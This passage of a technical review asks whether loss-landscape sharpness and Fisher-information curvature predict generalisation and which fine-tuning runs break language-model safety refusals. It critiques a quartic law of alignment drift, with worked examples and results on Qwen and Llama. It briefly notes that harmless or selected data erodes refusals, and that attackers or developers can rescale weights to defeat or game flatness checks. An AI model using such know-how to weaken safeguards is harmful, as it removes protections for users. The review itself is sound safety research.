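One can also treat all equivalent weights as a single point and measure sharpness on the space that remains. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, describe such a space for transformers. da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, use the idea to define geodesic sharpness:

max L(γ(1)) − L(γ(0)), over paths γ with a starting velocity of length at most ρ

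The paths are geodesics, the equivalent of straight lines in the reduced space, and they exclude movement between equivalent weights. For an attention head, the squared length of a velocity (ξ_Q, ξ_K) is

Tr[(QᵀQ)⁻¹ ξ_Qᵀξ_Q + (KᵀK)⁻¹ ξ_Kᵀξ_K]

This is a matrix version of measuring a change relative to the size of the weight, and it gives the same length for any A. In the two-weight example, a path multiplies both weights by eᴮ, so the loss becomes ½(e²ᴮ − 1)². If the size of B is at most 0.1, the loss rises by at most 0.0245 at both points. Within an ordinary distance of 0.1, the loss rises by at most about 0.01 at (1, 1) and 0.5 at (10, 0.1).

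The method handles the full symmetry between queries and keys, the similar symmetry between the value and output matrices, and the symmetry between LoRA's two thin matrices. For the other layers, da Silva and colleagues use adaptive sharpness instead. The extra matrix operations add little computation, because the amount grows mainly with the cube of each head's width, which was only 64 in their experiments. Most of the computation goes into forward and backward passes, as it does with adaptive sharpness.

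Geodesic sharpness still needs to be interpreted with caution. Da Silva and colleagues give two valid definitions of length, which produce different sharpness values, and the correlation between geodesic sharpness and test performance changed sign between tasks. The researchers tested BERT and CLIP, but Llama and many newer language models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on word position. Only matrices that commute with those rotations leave the attention scores unchanged, so the query–key symmetry in these models is much smaller, though the value–output symmetry is unaffected.

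| Measure | Value at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) | Transformer symmetries it handles | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive sharpness, as a curvature | 2 | Scaling of weights | About 20 gradient steps |
| Relative flatness | 1 | Scaling, and some mixing, for one layer | One Hessian-vector product per probe |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 4 | Scaling and attention mixing | One gradient per example |
| Geodesic sharpness | 0.0245 | Scaling and attention mixing | Similar to adaptive sharpness |

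### What stays the same

The quadratic form ΔᵀFΔ, which approximates twice the KL divergence caused by a small step Δ, needs no repair. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old. The step becomes JΔ and the Fisher information becomes J⁻ᵀFJ⁻¹, so

(JΔ)ᵀ (J⁻ᵀFJ⁻¹) (JΔ) = ΔᵀFΔ

The Js cancel, as we should expect, because the KL divergence compares two sets of answers and doesn't depend on how we write the weights.

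Rescaling does change the separate parts of the calculation. A step of (0.005, 0.005) from (1, 1) raises the product w₁w₂ from 1 to about 1.01. The rescaled step, (0.05, 0.0005) from (10, 0.1), produces the same rise.

| Quantity | From (1, 1) | From (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue of F | 2 | 100.01 |
| Length of the step | 0.007 | 0.050 |
| Cosine between the step and the top eigenvector | 1 | 0.02 |
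| ΔᵀFΔ | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The same change in the function lies entirely along the steep direction under one scaling of the weights and almost at right angles to it under the other. Whether fine-tuning "moves into the sharp directions" therefore depends partly on how the weights are scaled. So does any score that keeps only the part of a step along the top few eigenvectors.

Random projection has a related weakness, because its noise is proportional to the trace of F times the squared length of the step. That product is 0.0001 for the step from (1, 1) and 0.25 for the step from (10, 0.1), so the noise is 2,500 times as large for the second step, even though both steps change behaviour by the same amount.

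### Properties of the function and of the weights

How well a model does on new data depends only on the function it computes. So does its current susceptibility to jailbreaks, because two models that compute the same function respond identically to every attack prompt. The rescaling objection therefore applies in full to both properties. If rescaling changes a measure but not the function, the measure can't by itself explain either property.

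Sharpness might still correlate with a model's behaviour, because training doesn't pick at random among sets of weights that give the same answers. Dinh and colleagues accept that, among the solutions standard training finds, those that generalise well tend to be flatter. But such a correlation depends on how people train their models. A developer could also rescale a model to improve its score on a flatness test without changing any of its answers.

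Safety fragility is different, because the function alone doesn't determine what fine-tuning will do. Suppose a product of 1 stands for safe behaviour in the two-weight model, and someone fine-tunes the model on the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 2)². The table shows the product after one step of each of three training methods, with a learning rate of 0.001. Adam is a standard optimiser for language models, and its first step moves every weight by the same amount. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, or by a substitute where there is no inverse.

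| Method | Product from (1, 1) | Product from (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.002 | 1.100 |
| Adam, first step | 1.002 | 1.010 |
| Natural gradient descent | 1.001 | 1.001 |

Under gradient descent, the function moves 50 times as far from the second starting point as from the first, and the safety loss rises 2,500 times as much. The top eigenvalue predicts this correctly, because the product changes by very nearly the learning rate times w₁² + w₂². Sensitivity to rescaling is useful here, since a measure that gave both models the same score would miss the difference. But the right measure of fragility depends on the optimiser. With Adam, the function moves only 5 times as far from the second starting point as from the first, and with natural gradient descent it moves equally far from both.

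*Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2023) uses the same effect to speed up training, by moving a model to equivalent weights with a steeper gradient and continuing from there. Kristiadi and colleagues explain that the path changes because, in practice, gradient descent uses the same metric whatever the coordinates. If the metric were adjusted to match the coordinates, the path would stay the same.

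Fine-tuning doesn't quickly undo a rescaling either. The loss is constant along a set of equivalent weights, so its gradient has no component in that direction. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) confirms this in a small attention model. The component was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero up to rounding error, compared with 0.35 for a random direction. In the two-weight model, very small gradient steps keep w₁² − w₂² constant, at 0 from the first starting point and 99.99 from the second. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, gradually reduces the imbalance.

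The advantage of the flatter starting point may be temporary. If fine-tuning continues long enough, both models in the example end up with a product of 2, so curvature predicts only how soon the safe behaviour disappears. In a large model with many possible solutions, the path training takes may also affect where it ends. Emergent misalignment belongs in the same category as fragility because it also results from fine-tuning. For models with public weights, low curvature offers little protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker can rescale the weights first or use a different optimiser.

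### Comparing checkpoints and model families

Raw sharpness is most informative for comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during a single training run, because they share an architecture, coordinates and an optimiser, and nobody has rescaled the weights between saves. The same applies to fine-tuned versions of one base model.

Some of the change in curvature during a run may have nothing to do with behaviour. Where a normalisation layer cancels the scale of some weights, the gradient is at right angles to the weight vector. Each plain gradient step therefore makes the vector slightly longer, as the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle is longer than either other side. If the vector's length doubles, the curvature with respect to those weights falls to a quarter, although the function is unchanged. Recording the vector's length alongside the curvature, or also measuring adaptive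 sharpness, would help to reveal such changes.

*A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Miyagawa, 2026) also warns that the raw size of a transformer's weights may be misleading. It conjectures that quantities corrected for symmetry could give early warning of abrupt changes in training. Its only experiment, on a network with two hidden units and 96 data points, illustrated the mathematics but did not test whether these quantities give early warning.

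Comparisons across model families are much harder to interpret. No rescaling turns a Llama model into a Qwen model, and the two may differ in depth, width and the placement of normalisation layers. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* compares models only if they have the same architecture and are evaluated on the same data. A sharpness threshold that separates safe from fragile versions of one model therefore can't be assumed to work for another family. Adaptive and geodesic measures remove arbitrary differences in scale, but a 1% change to every weight can still have a different effect in a deeper or wider network. It would be fairer to compare how much each model's answers to the same prompts change after the same fine-tuning, but that requires fine-tuning each model.

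## Do flatter solutions generalise better?

Before anyone applied flatness to safety, researchers used it to predict generalisation, which is how well a network does on data it did not train on. They usually measure this by the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on new data and its error on the training data. In early results, flatter solutions generalised better, but the relationship weakened as researchers tested more kinds of model and paid closer attention to training settings.

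### The original idea

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. They preferred flat minima because the weights there can be specified less precisely than where the loss rises steeply, and so take less information to describe. Doubling the range in which a weight can vary saves one bit. A network with a shorter description is simpler, and should be less likely to have fitted chance patterns in its training data.

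They tested a training method that looks for flat regions on a small problem, learning from 200 noisy examples to tell which side of a line a point is on. The lowest possible error was 9.27%. Ten networks trained in the ordinary way had errors 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above this, while ten trained for flatness from the same starting weights were at most 0.25 points above it. However, the flatness method also switched off all but one of the 20 hidden units and ignored the irrelevant input, so the two groups differed in more than flatness.

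### Large batches and sharp minima

Training usually estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of 10% of the training data, using five random starts for each. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss they could find in a small box around the final weights. The last column of the table divides the large-batch sharpness by the small-batch sharpness.

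| Network and dataset | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Ratio of sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (digits) | 98.0% | 97.8% | 167 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 223 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 (photos) | 80.0% | 77.3% | 25 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 107 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 (photos) | 49.6% | 46.5% | 9 |
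| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 33 |

The sharper version was less accurate every time, but the increase in sharpness poorly predicted how much accuracy fell. On MNIST, sharpness increased 167-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while the shallow CIFAR-100 network became only nine times sharper and lost about 3 points.

Batch size also affects more than sharpness. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) points out that small-batch training had moved the weights farther from their starting point. Large batches also mean fewer updates. One pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 10 updates with the large batches and about 195 with the small ones. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that later work traced the gap to the number of updates and eliminated it by adjusting that number. Keskar and colleagues themselves found that measures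 such as training on altered copies of the images (data augmentation) narrowed the gap but still led to relatively sharp minima.

### Comparing thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger test in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven training settings with three possible values each. They stopped training each network at about the same training loss, because differences in that loss could predict generalisation. They ranked the networks by each of more than 40 measures and compared these rankings with the networks' generalisation gaps.

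The score, Kendall's τ, is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. Measures based on sharpness did best overall. A worst-case measure that allows for the size of each weight scored 0.484, so it put about 74% of pairs in the right order. The Fisher–Rao norm scored only 0.078.

Jiang and colleagues recognised that a training setting can affect both sharpness and generalisation, and so produce a correlation between them even if neither affects the other. In their example, a measure that records a network's depth and otherwise guesses at random would score 0.362. To reduce this problem, they also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results. The depth measure's score fell to 0.11, while the best sharpness measure's score rose to 0.516.

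This is good evidence for sharpness, but one setting still varies in each comparison and could affect both sharpness and generalisation. Jiang and colleagues also ranked the networks by that setting, in the direction researchers generally believe improves generalisation. The table compares this ranking with the ranking by sharpness.

| Setting that varies | τ using sharpness | τ using the setting itself |
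|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.570 | 0.652 |
| Dropout (random silencing of units) | 0.148 | 0.969 |
| Learning rate | 0.762 | 0.733 |
| Depth | 0.824 | 0.909 |
| Optimiser | 0.297 | −0.055 |
| Weight decay | 0.741 | 0.735 |
| Width | 0.269 | 0.171 |

Sharpness was clearly better than the setting itself at predicting generalisation only for the choice of optimiser. For width, it was better by a smaller margin. Its advantage is that a single number has some predictive power for all seven settings. But someone who already knew how two networks had been trained would often learn little more about which generalises better by measuring their sharpness.

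Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) showed in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that averages can also hide complete failures. They evaluated 24 measures on 1.6 million pairs of experiments. Each test compared two configurations that differed in one respect, with ten random seeds for each, and they discarded differences too small to distinguish from noise. Every measure had at least one test in which it always predicted the wrong direction. One flatness measure worked when network depth increased from 3 to 4 but failed completely when depth increased from 4 to 5.

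Some measures did well in a large majority of the tests, and one failure among so many doesn't discredit a measure. A warning system has to meet a higher standard, though, because its users can't tell in advance whether their model is one of the exceptions.

### Training for flatness

Meanwhile, researchers had begun to train for flatness directly, and this worked well. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced SAM, which makes each update in four steps:

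1. Compute the gradient at the current weights.
2. Move a short distance ρ uphill along it.
3. Compute the gradient there.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with this second gradient.

This takes two gradients per update, so Foret and colleagues allowed ordinary training twice as many passes through the data. SAM still did better in most cases. It reduced a wide residual network's error on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%, and a 152-layer network's error on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, from 20.3% to 18.4%. The gains were greatest when many training labels were wrong. At the highest noise level, 80%, accuracy on clean test images rose from 26.2% to 77.9%.

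SAM also reduced curvature, as intended. In one network, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM. These results are consistent with the idea that flatness causes good generalisation and should therefore predict it.

### Transformers and unfamiliar data

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* tested that prediction on newer models, using adaptive sharpness so that rescaling the weights would not distort the results. In most of the main experiments, adaptive sharpness was the largest rise in loss when every weight could change by up to 0.2% of its size. The researchers calculated it both with and without normalising the model's outputs, because without normalisation a classifier can look flatter just by becoming more confident.

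They found no close correlation between sharpness and test error. They also checked whether the flattest models all did well, even if some sharp ones did too, and this did not hold either.

The first group was 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. Sharpness and error were almost uncorrelated when the outputs were normalised. Without normalisation the correlation was negative, so flatter models tended to have higher error.

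The second group was 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and text. All but the original had been fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. Sharpness didn't predict which models did best on ordinary ImageNet photos, but the sharper models consistently did better on sketches, artistic renditions and unusually difficult photos.

The learning rate may explain why the flatter models did worse on unfamiliar images. Higher rates tended to produce flatter models, but they also changed more of the features CLIP had learned from its original, much larger dataset. Those original features work better on unfamiliar images.

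The third group was 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the random seed differed between them. All had very similar scores on ordinary test sentences, but in the larger collection of models they came from, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on one set of sentences designed to expose shortcuts. The correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04, even on the sets where the models differed widely.

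To check whether the earlier results were due to transformers or large datasets, the researchers also trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and tried 12 definitions of sharpness. Among residual networks trained with the same data augmentation, flatter ones had lower error. Across all the residual networks, the correlation τ was 0.30 with one version of the main measure and −0.36 with the other. For the transformers, it was as low as −0.68. Sharpness correlated most clearly with the learning rate within groups that shared the same augmentation, so even the positive correlations in those groups may largely reflect the learning rate.

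A better definition of sharpness might not solve this. The researchers analysed a simple linear model in which average-case sharpness, suitably scaled, equals the sum of the sizes of the coefficients, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest of them. Coefficients of (3, 0, 0) give 3 on both measures, while (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) gives 4.5 and 1.5, so the first solution is flatter on the average-case measure and the second is flatter on the worst-case measure. Which one generalises better depends on whether the true answer involves a few inputs or many, and we can't tell that from the curvature alone.

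### Why SAM can work when sharpness predicts poorly

SAM changes every update, so it affects the path the weights take and the features the network learns, as well as the sharpness of the final solution. Any of these could improve generalisation. SAM's success therefore shows that the whole procedure is useful, but not that we can tell which of two finished models generalises better by measuring their sharpness.

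Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, showed that flatness and good generalisation do not always occur together, using networks small enough to analyse. Each input was a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer was the product of the first two. Their experiments used 30 numbers per input and 100 training examples. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

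| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| Without bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| With bias terms | No | No |
| With simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Wen and colleagues prove that when a network has bias terms (constants added to each unit's input), a solution can be as flat as any that fits the training data, yet fail on every unseen input. Such a solution memorises the data by dedicating one hidden unit to each training example. In the network with layer normalisation, some equally flat solutions generalise and others don't, so flatness can't explain why SAM finds one that generalises.

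Foret and colleagues found an early hint of this. SAM leaves out some second-order terms to save computation. When they put these terms back, which should have helped it minimise sharpness better, the results got worse.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that SAM doesn't always lead to flatter solutions. They trained image networks, including vision transformers, with and without SAM, data augmentation and weight decay. For each of ten seeds, all versions started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order. Networks trained with these additions were often sharper, by the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, but generalised better and handled corrupted images better. This needn't contradict the drop in the largest eigenvalue that Foret and colleagues reported, since the measures are different.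 But it makes flatness a less convincing explanation of SAM's gains.

The same reasoning leaves room for SAM to be useful in safety training even if sharpness can't identify the safer model.

### The evidence since 2025

Mason-Williams and colleagues also found that the relationship depends on how the networks were trained. Flatter networks had smaller generalisation gaps when trained without augmentation, weight decay or SAM, but not when trained with both augmentation and SAM.

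They suggest that sharpness partly reflects how fine a distinction the network has to draw. In a simpler experiment, they trained small networks to separate points on an inner circle from points on an outer one, and moved the circles closer together. Every network classified the test data perfectly, but sharpness rose as the gap shrank. Training on random labels also raised sharpness, in some cases by orders of magnitude more, so very high sharpness can still accompany memorisation. Similarly, a model that distinguishes dangerous requests from very similar harmless ones might be sharper than one that refuses crudely, without being less safe.

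*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) also gives new theoretical support for the idea that flatter solutions generalise better. It covers functions of strings of zeros and ones. Any such function can be written as a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether a chosen set of positions contains an even number of ones. Lintilhac and Shaikh hand-design a small transformer that computes a sum of ω parities over D positions each, and show that the trace of its Hessian grows no faster than ωD³.

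They then prove an upper limit on the test error of any trained transformer that fits its training data perfectly and whose weights and sharpness are no greater than those of the hand-designed one. In their experiments, trained models were below both thresholds by a factor of roughly 100. For one function of 20-digit binary strings, the limit becomes informative at 8,192 training examples if they estimate part of it by measurement. Without measurement, it needs about 2 billion examples, although there are only about a million possible strings. The proof relies on weight size as well as flatness, and it assumes that the test and training data come from the same distribution.

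*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another measure of sharpness and reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation. There is much less evidence on LoRA. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) offers a method for finding flat solutions when fine-tuning with LoRA, but notes that researchers have barely examined whether sharpness and generalisation are correlated there.

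### What carries over to safety

Most of the evidence that flatter solutions generalise better concerns new data of the same kind as the training data, but unsafe behaviour often appears on other kinds of input. Emergent misalignment, for example, shows up on questions unrelated to the fine-tuning data. The CLIP and BERT experiments are closer to this situation, and in them flatness was either uninformative or associated with worse results. A flat minimum of the fine-tuning loss is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave well in unrelated conversations.

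The evidence on flatness and generalisation counts less against using sharpness to predict safety fragility, where the weights change and the test prompts stay the same, but confounding is a problem in both cases. In an invented example, a developer fine-tunes eight copies of a model, changing only the learning rate and the random seed, then measures the sharpness of the fine-tuning loss and the attack success rate for each copy.

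| Run | Learning rate | Sharpness | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 31 | 7% |
| 2 | Low | 35 | 3% |
| 3 | Low | 38 | 9% |
| 4 | Low | 44 | 5% |
| 5 | High | 10 | 42% |
| 6 | High | 12 | 47% |
| 7 | High | 15 | 51% |
| 8 | High | 18 | 38% |

In 22 of the 28 possible pairs, the flatter run is the less safe one, which gives a τ of −0.57. Flatness is a warning sign here because the high learning rate both made the runs flatter and damaged their refusals. Among runs with the same learning rate, the flatter one is less safe in only 6 of 12 pairs, which is no better than chance. The developer could have got the same warning from the learning rate alone, and the sharpness alarm would stop working if every run used the same rate.

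A more convincing experiment would keep the data and settings fixed and vary only the seed, as in the BERT comparison. If sharpness still separated the safe runs from the unsafe ones, it would give the developer new information.

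## Can curvature predict which fine-tuning runs will break safety?

Fine-tuning a model on school mathematics often weakens its refusals of dangerous requests, even though the training gives it no obvious reason to stop refusing. Springer and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning barely affects refusals at first, but that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends the path of the weights towards the directions on which refusals depend. If so, a developer could measure the bend before training and know which runs to worry about.

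### The quartic law

Springer and colleagues start from the idealised case where the model's answers to harmful prompts are already perfectly safe. The safety loss then has zero gradient, and a small change Δ in the weights raises it by about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix on the safety data.

The eigenvectors of F with the d largest eigenvalues span what they call the sensitive subspace. Movement inside it damages refusals quickly, and movement outside it hardly matters. Let P be the projection onto this subspace, g the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and H the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

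- Low-rank sensitivity: the eigenvalues of F inside the subspace are all at least λ, and those outside it add up to almost nothing.
- Initial orthogonality: ‖Pg‖ is close to zero, so fine-tuning sets off almost at right angles to the subspace.
- Curvature coupling: ‖F^½PHg‖ is at least γ, a positive number.

Gradient descent moves the weights along −g, where g is the initial gradient. After a time t, roughly the learning rate times the number of steps, the gradient has changed by about −tHg, where H is the Hessian. This gives the weights an extra velocity of tHg, which adds up to an extra displacement of ½t²Hg. If Hg points partly into the sensitive subspace, this coupling makes the weights drift into it, even though g does not point there.

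The factor F^½ weights this drift by the harm it does. The weighted drift is at least about ½γt², so the safety loss, which is half its square, is at least about γ²t⁴/8. Under this quartic law, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

If g points into the sensitive subspace from the start, drift grows in proportion to t and damage in proportion to t². Springer and colleagues call this the first-order regime and consider it the simpler case, in which training directly changes safety-relevant behaviour.

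### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, both starting at 0. The fine-tuning loss is ax + bxy and the safety loss is ½λy², so only y affects safety. The gradient of the fine-tuning loss is (a + by, bx), which is (a, 0) at the start. Anyone who checked only this first gradient would conclude that the run was harmless.

As training lowers x, however, the second part of the gradient, bx, becomes negative, and gradient descent begins to push y upwards. Since x ≈ −at, y grows at a rate of about abt, which gives

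y ≈ abt²/2, and safety loss ≈ λa²b²t⁴/8

With λ = 100, a = 1 and b = 0.1, the safety loss is 0.125 at t = 1 and about 2 at t = 2. A rise of 0.125 multiplies the typical probability of a safe answer by 0.88, while a rise of 2 multiplies it by 0.14. If b were zero, y would never move and safety would be unaffected.

### Testing the argument

#### A model that is not quite optimal

If the model's safe answers are not already perfect, the safety loss can have a slope, and fine-tuning can do damage from the first step. Suppose the safety loss in the example is ½λy² − 0.01x. At t = 0.1, the slope adds 0.001 to the safety loss and the quartic term adds only 0.0000125. The quartic term is the smaller of the two until t is about 0.43.

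In an appendix, Springer and colleagues no longer assume that the model is optimal, only that every small step Δ raises the safety loss by at least ½ΔᵀFΔ minus a multiple of ‖Δ‖³. The model's answers don't have to be perfect under this weaker assumption, but the safety loss still can't have any slope where fine-tuning starts, because a tiny step downhill would lower the loss and violate the assumption. Before fine-tuning, the two models they tested scored 1.11 and 1.24 for harmfulness on a scale that starts at 1, so they were close to optimal but probably not exactly optimal.

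A theory that keeps the first-order term can also explain why safety training is fragile. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) study the probability that a model gives an aligned answer. To first order, each change in this probability contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the answer will be aligned, given what the model has written so far. The factor shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, but reaches zero only when an aligned answer is either certain or impossible.

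Huang and colleagues assume that how one training example affects the model's other answers stays roughly stable during fine-tuning, so their account doesn't need curvature to bend the training path. They still predict that later fine-tuning can reverse alignment, and faster when the earlier training data were less varied. They found such reversals in experiments on safety training, emergent misalignment and sentiment. So when harmless fine-tuning erodes safety, that alone is not evidence for curvature coupling.

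#### A gradient that is not quite orthogonal

Early in training, an initial gradient that is slightly non-orthogonal can also raise the safety loss more than the quartic effect does. If the fine-tuning loss in the example is ax + bxy − 0.1y, about a tenth of the initial gradient points along y. The safety loss at t = 0.5 is then 25 times as high as in the original example.

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that real runs start out orthogonal. It tracks a direction in a model's activations (its internal signals) that points back towards behaviour from the large early phases of training. The change in activations had a cosine of 0.43 with this direction after a single update and 0.65 by step 20. Blocking movement along this direction reduced harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5%.

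This is good evidence that the direction matters, but it concerns activations, while the orthogonality condition concerns weights. A direct test would compare the first fine-tuning gradient with the leading eigenvectors of F. The result would depend partly on how the weights are scaled, as with any angle between weight vectors.

#### A bound for short times

The quartic law has a more serious mathematical problem. Springer and colleagues state that it holds from the start of training up to some time t₀, but their proof gives a lower bound of γ²t⁴/8 minus a remainder proportional to t³. When t is small, the remainder is larger than the t⁴ term, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. When t is large, terms that the proof leaves out of the drift dominate. At best, the bound is informative for a limited period in between, if such a period exists.

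A variation on the two-weight example shows that this gap matters. If the safety loss is ½λ(y − 0.05x²)², the safest weights lie along a curve instead of the straight line y = 0. At the starting point, the Fisher information and all three parts of the Alignment Instability Condition are unchanged. But fine-tuning happens to follow the curve almost exactly, so the safety loss grows as t⁸ instead of t⁴. At t = 2, it is about 0.0002, compared with 2 in the original example.

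| Version of the example | Safety loss at t = 0.5 | At t = 1 | At t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.008 | 0.125 | 2.0 |
| Safety loss has a slope of 0.01 along x | 0.013 | 0.135 | 2.0 |
| A tenth of the initial gradient points along y | 0.20 | 1.1 | 8.1 |
| The safest weights lie on a curve | Below 0.00000001 | 0.0000008 | 0.0002 |

Another appendix by Springer and colleagues does allow the sensitive subspace to rotate as the weights move. It also requires γ to exceed ρ, which reflects the speed of rotation, and this would exclude the curved example. The correction for rotation is ρt², which grows as fast as the drift itself and can cancel it, although they describe the effect of rotation as constant factors and lower-order corrections. To forecast damage, one would therefore have to measure both γ and ρ.

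#### Counting λ twice

In the formal statement of the law, the damage is proportional to λγ²t⁴, but γ already includes √λ through F^½. The proof in the appendix arrives at γ²t⁴, without the extra λ. In the example, γ = √λ × ab = 1, so γ²t⁴/8 gives the correct safety loss of 0.125 at t = 1. The extra λ raises this to 12.5.

The extra λ seems to come from an informal version of the theorem in the introduction, where it is correct because the drift is measured without F^½. For a single model, the error changes only the law's unspecified constant and not the exponent, but it matters when comparing models. If λ is four times as large and a and b stay the same, the damage is four times as large, but the formal statement would make it sixteen times as large.

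#### "Inevitable"

Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable" under their condition, and elsewhere describe fragility as an intrinsic property of gradient descent. Their theorem supports at most the first, conditional claim, and it does not show how often real fine-tuning runs meet the condition. Springer and colleagues checked for low-rank sensitivity in real models, but not for initial orthogonality or curvature coupling.

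Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), all four of whom worked on the original paper, are more careful in a later abstract listed under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*. They call the three properties "sufficient" for degradation and write that protection based on a fixed set of directions "can fail". This describes more clearly what the theory is meant to prove, although the curved example shows that the properties are sufficient only with the added limit on rotation.

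### The experiments

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, two small open models, on seven datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They then gave each model 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

They labelled three of the datasets benign: dialogue summaries (SamSum), 100 random Alpaca instructions and 100 school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They labelled three others seemingly benign: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and "Alpaca Top 100". Other researchers had selected this last set by looking for ordinary Alpaca examples likely to damage safety. The openly harmful set, Pure Bad, contains 100 dangerous requests with compliant answers.

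| Fine-tuning data | Full, Qwen | Full, Llama | LoRA, Qwen | LoRA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
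| Pure Bad | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Springer and colleagues report two fine-tuning runs that did not increase harmfulness, although they write that all fine-tuning did. Llama scored 1.11 before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on either summaries or mathematics. The same mathematics problems raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to 3.63. A dataset's effect on safety therefore also depends on the model and the training method.

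To test whether geometry accounts for these differences, they calculated an Overlap Score for each run. They estimated F from the original model's gradients on 100 safe answers, and found that its eigenvalues fell off steeply, although a sample of 100 produces some of that drop automatically. They then took the weight change from each finished run, ΔW, and computed

Overlap Score = ΔWᵀ F ΔW

after compressing both with the same random projection. The score estimates ΔᵀFΔ, which is twice the predicted rise in safety loss. They calculated it for each weight matrix and averaged the results within each layer.

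#### Full fine-tuning

Under full fine-tuning, the Overlap Score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones, even though it uses only safe answers and weight changes. The medical and financial datasets scored similarly to Pure Bad, and the benign datasets scored substantially lower.

The exception was Alpaca Top 100, which the score did not clearly separate from the benign sets. Full fine-tuning on it gave Llama a harmfulness score of 3.70, compared with 1.76 for the random Alpaca set, which has the same number of examples from the same collection. Developers need a warning about Alpaca Top 100 more than about the other dangerous datasets. A developer who read the medical or financial data might well notice the bad advice, but would have little reason to suspect the Alpaca examples.

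Springer and colleagues suggest that the cause may be noise from the random projection or the variety of the Alpaca examples. The earlier researchers found those examples by matching gradients, a first-order method, on a different model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. In this case, that method found dangerous data that the curvature-based score missed.

School mathematics is another difficult case. Springer and colleagues count it among the benign datasets with low overlap, but full fine-tuning on it gave Qwen a harmfulness score of 3.42, much closer to the 3.86 from bad medical advice than to the 2.15 from dialogue summaries. On Qwen, the Overlap Score seems to have reflected whether a dataset was labelled benign better than how much damage it did.

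It is also unclear how much of the successful separation comes from curvature. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a similar estimate for the loss of pre-trained abilities and splits it into the squared distance the weights moved and the curvature along the direction of movement. A run can therefore have a high Overlap Score just because its weights moved a long way.

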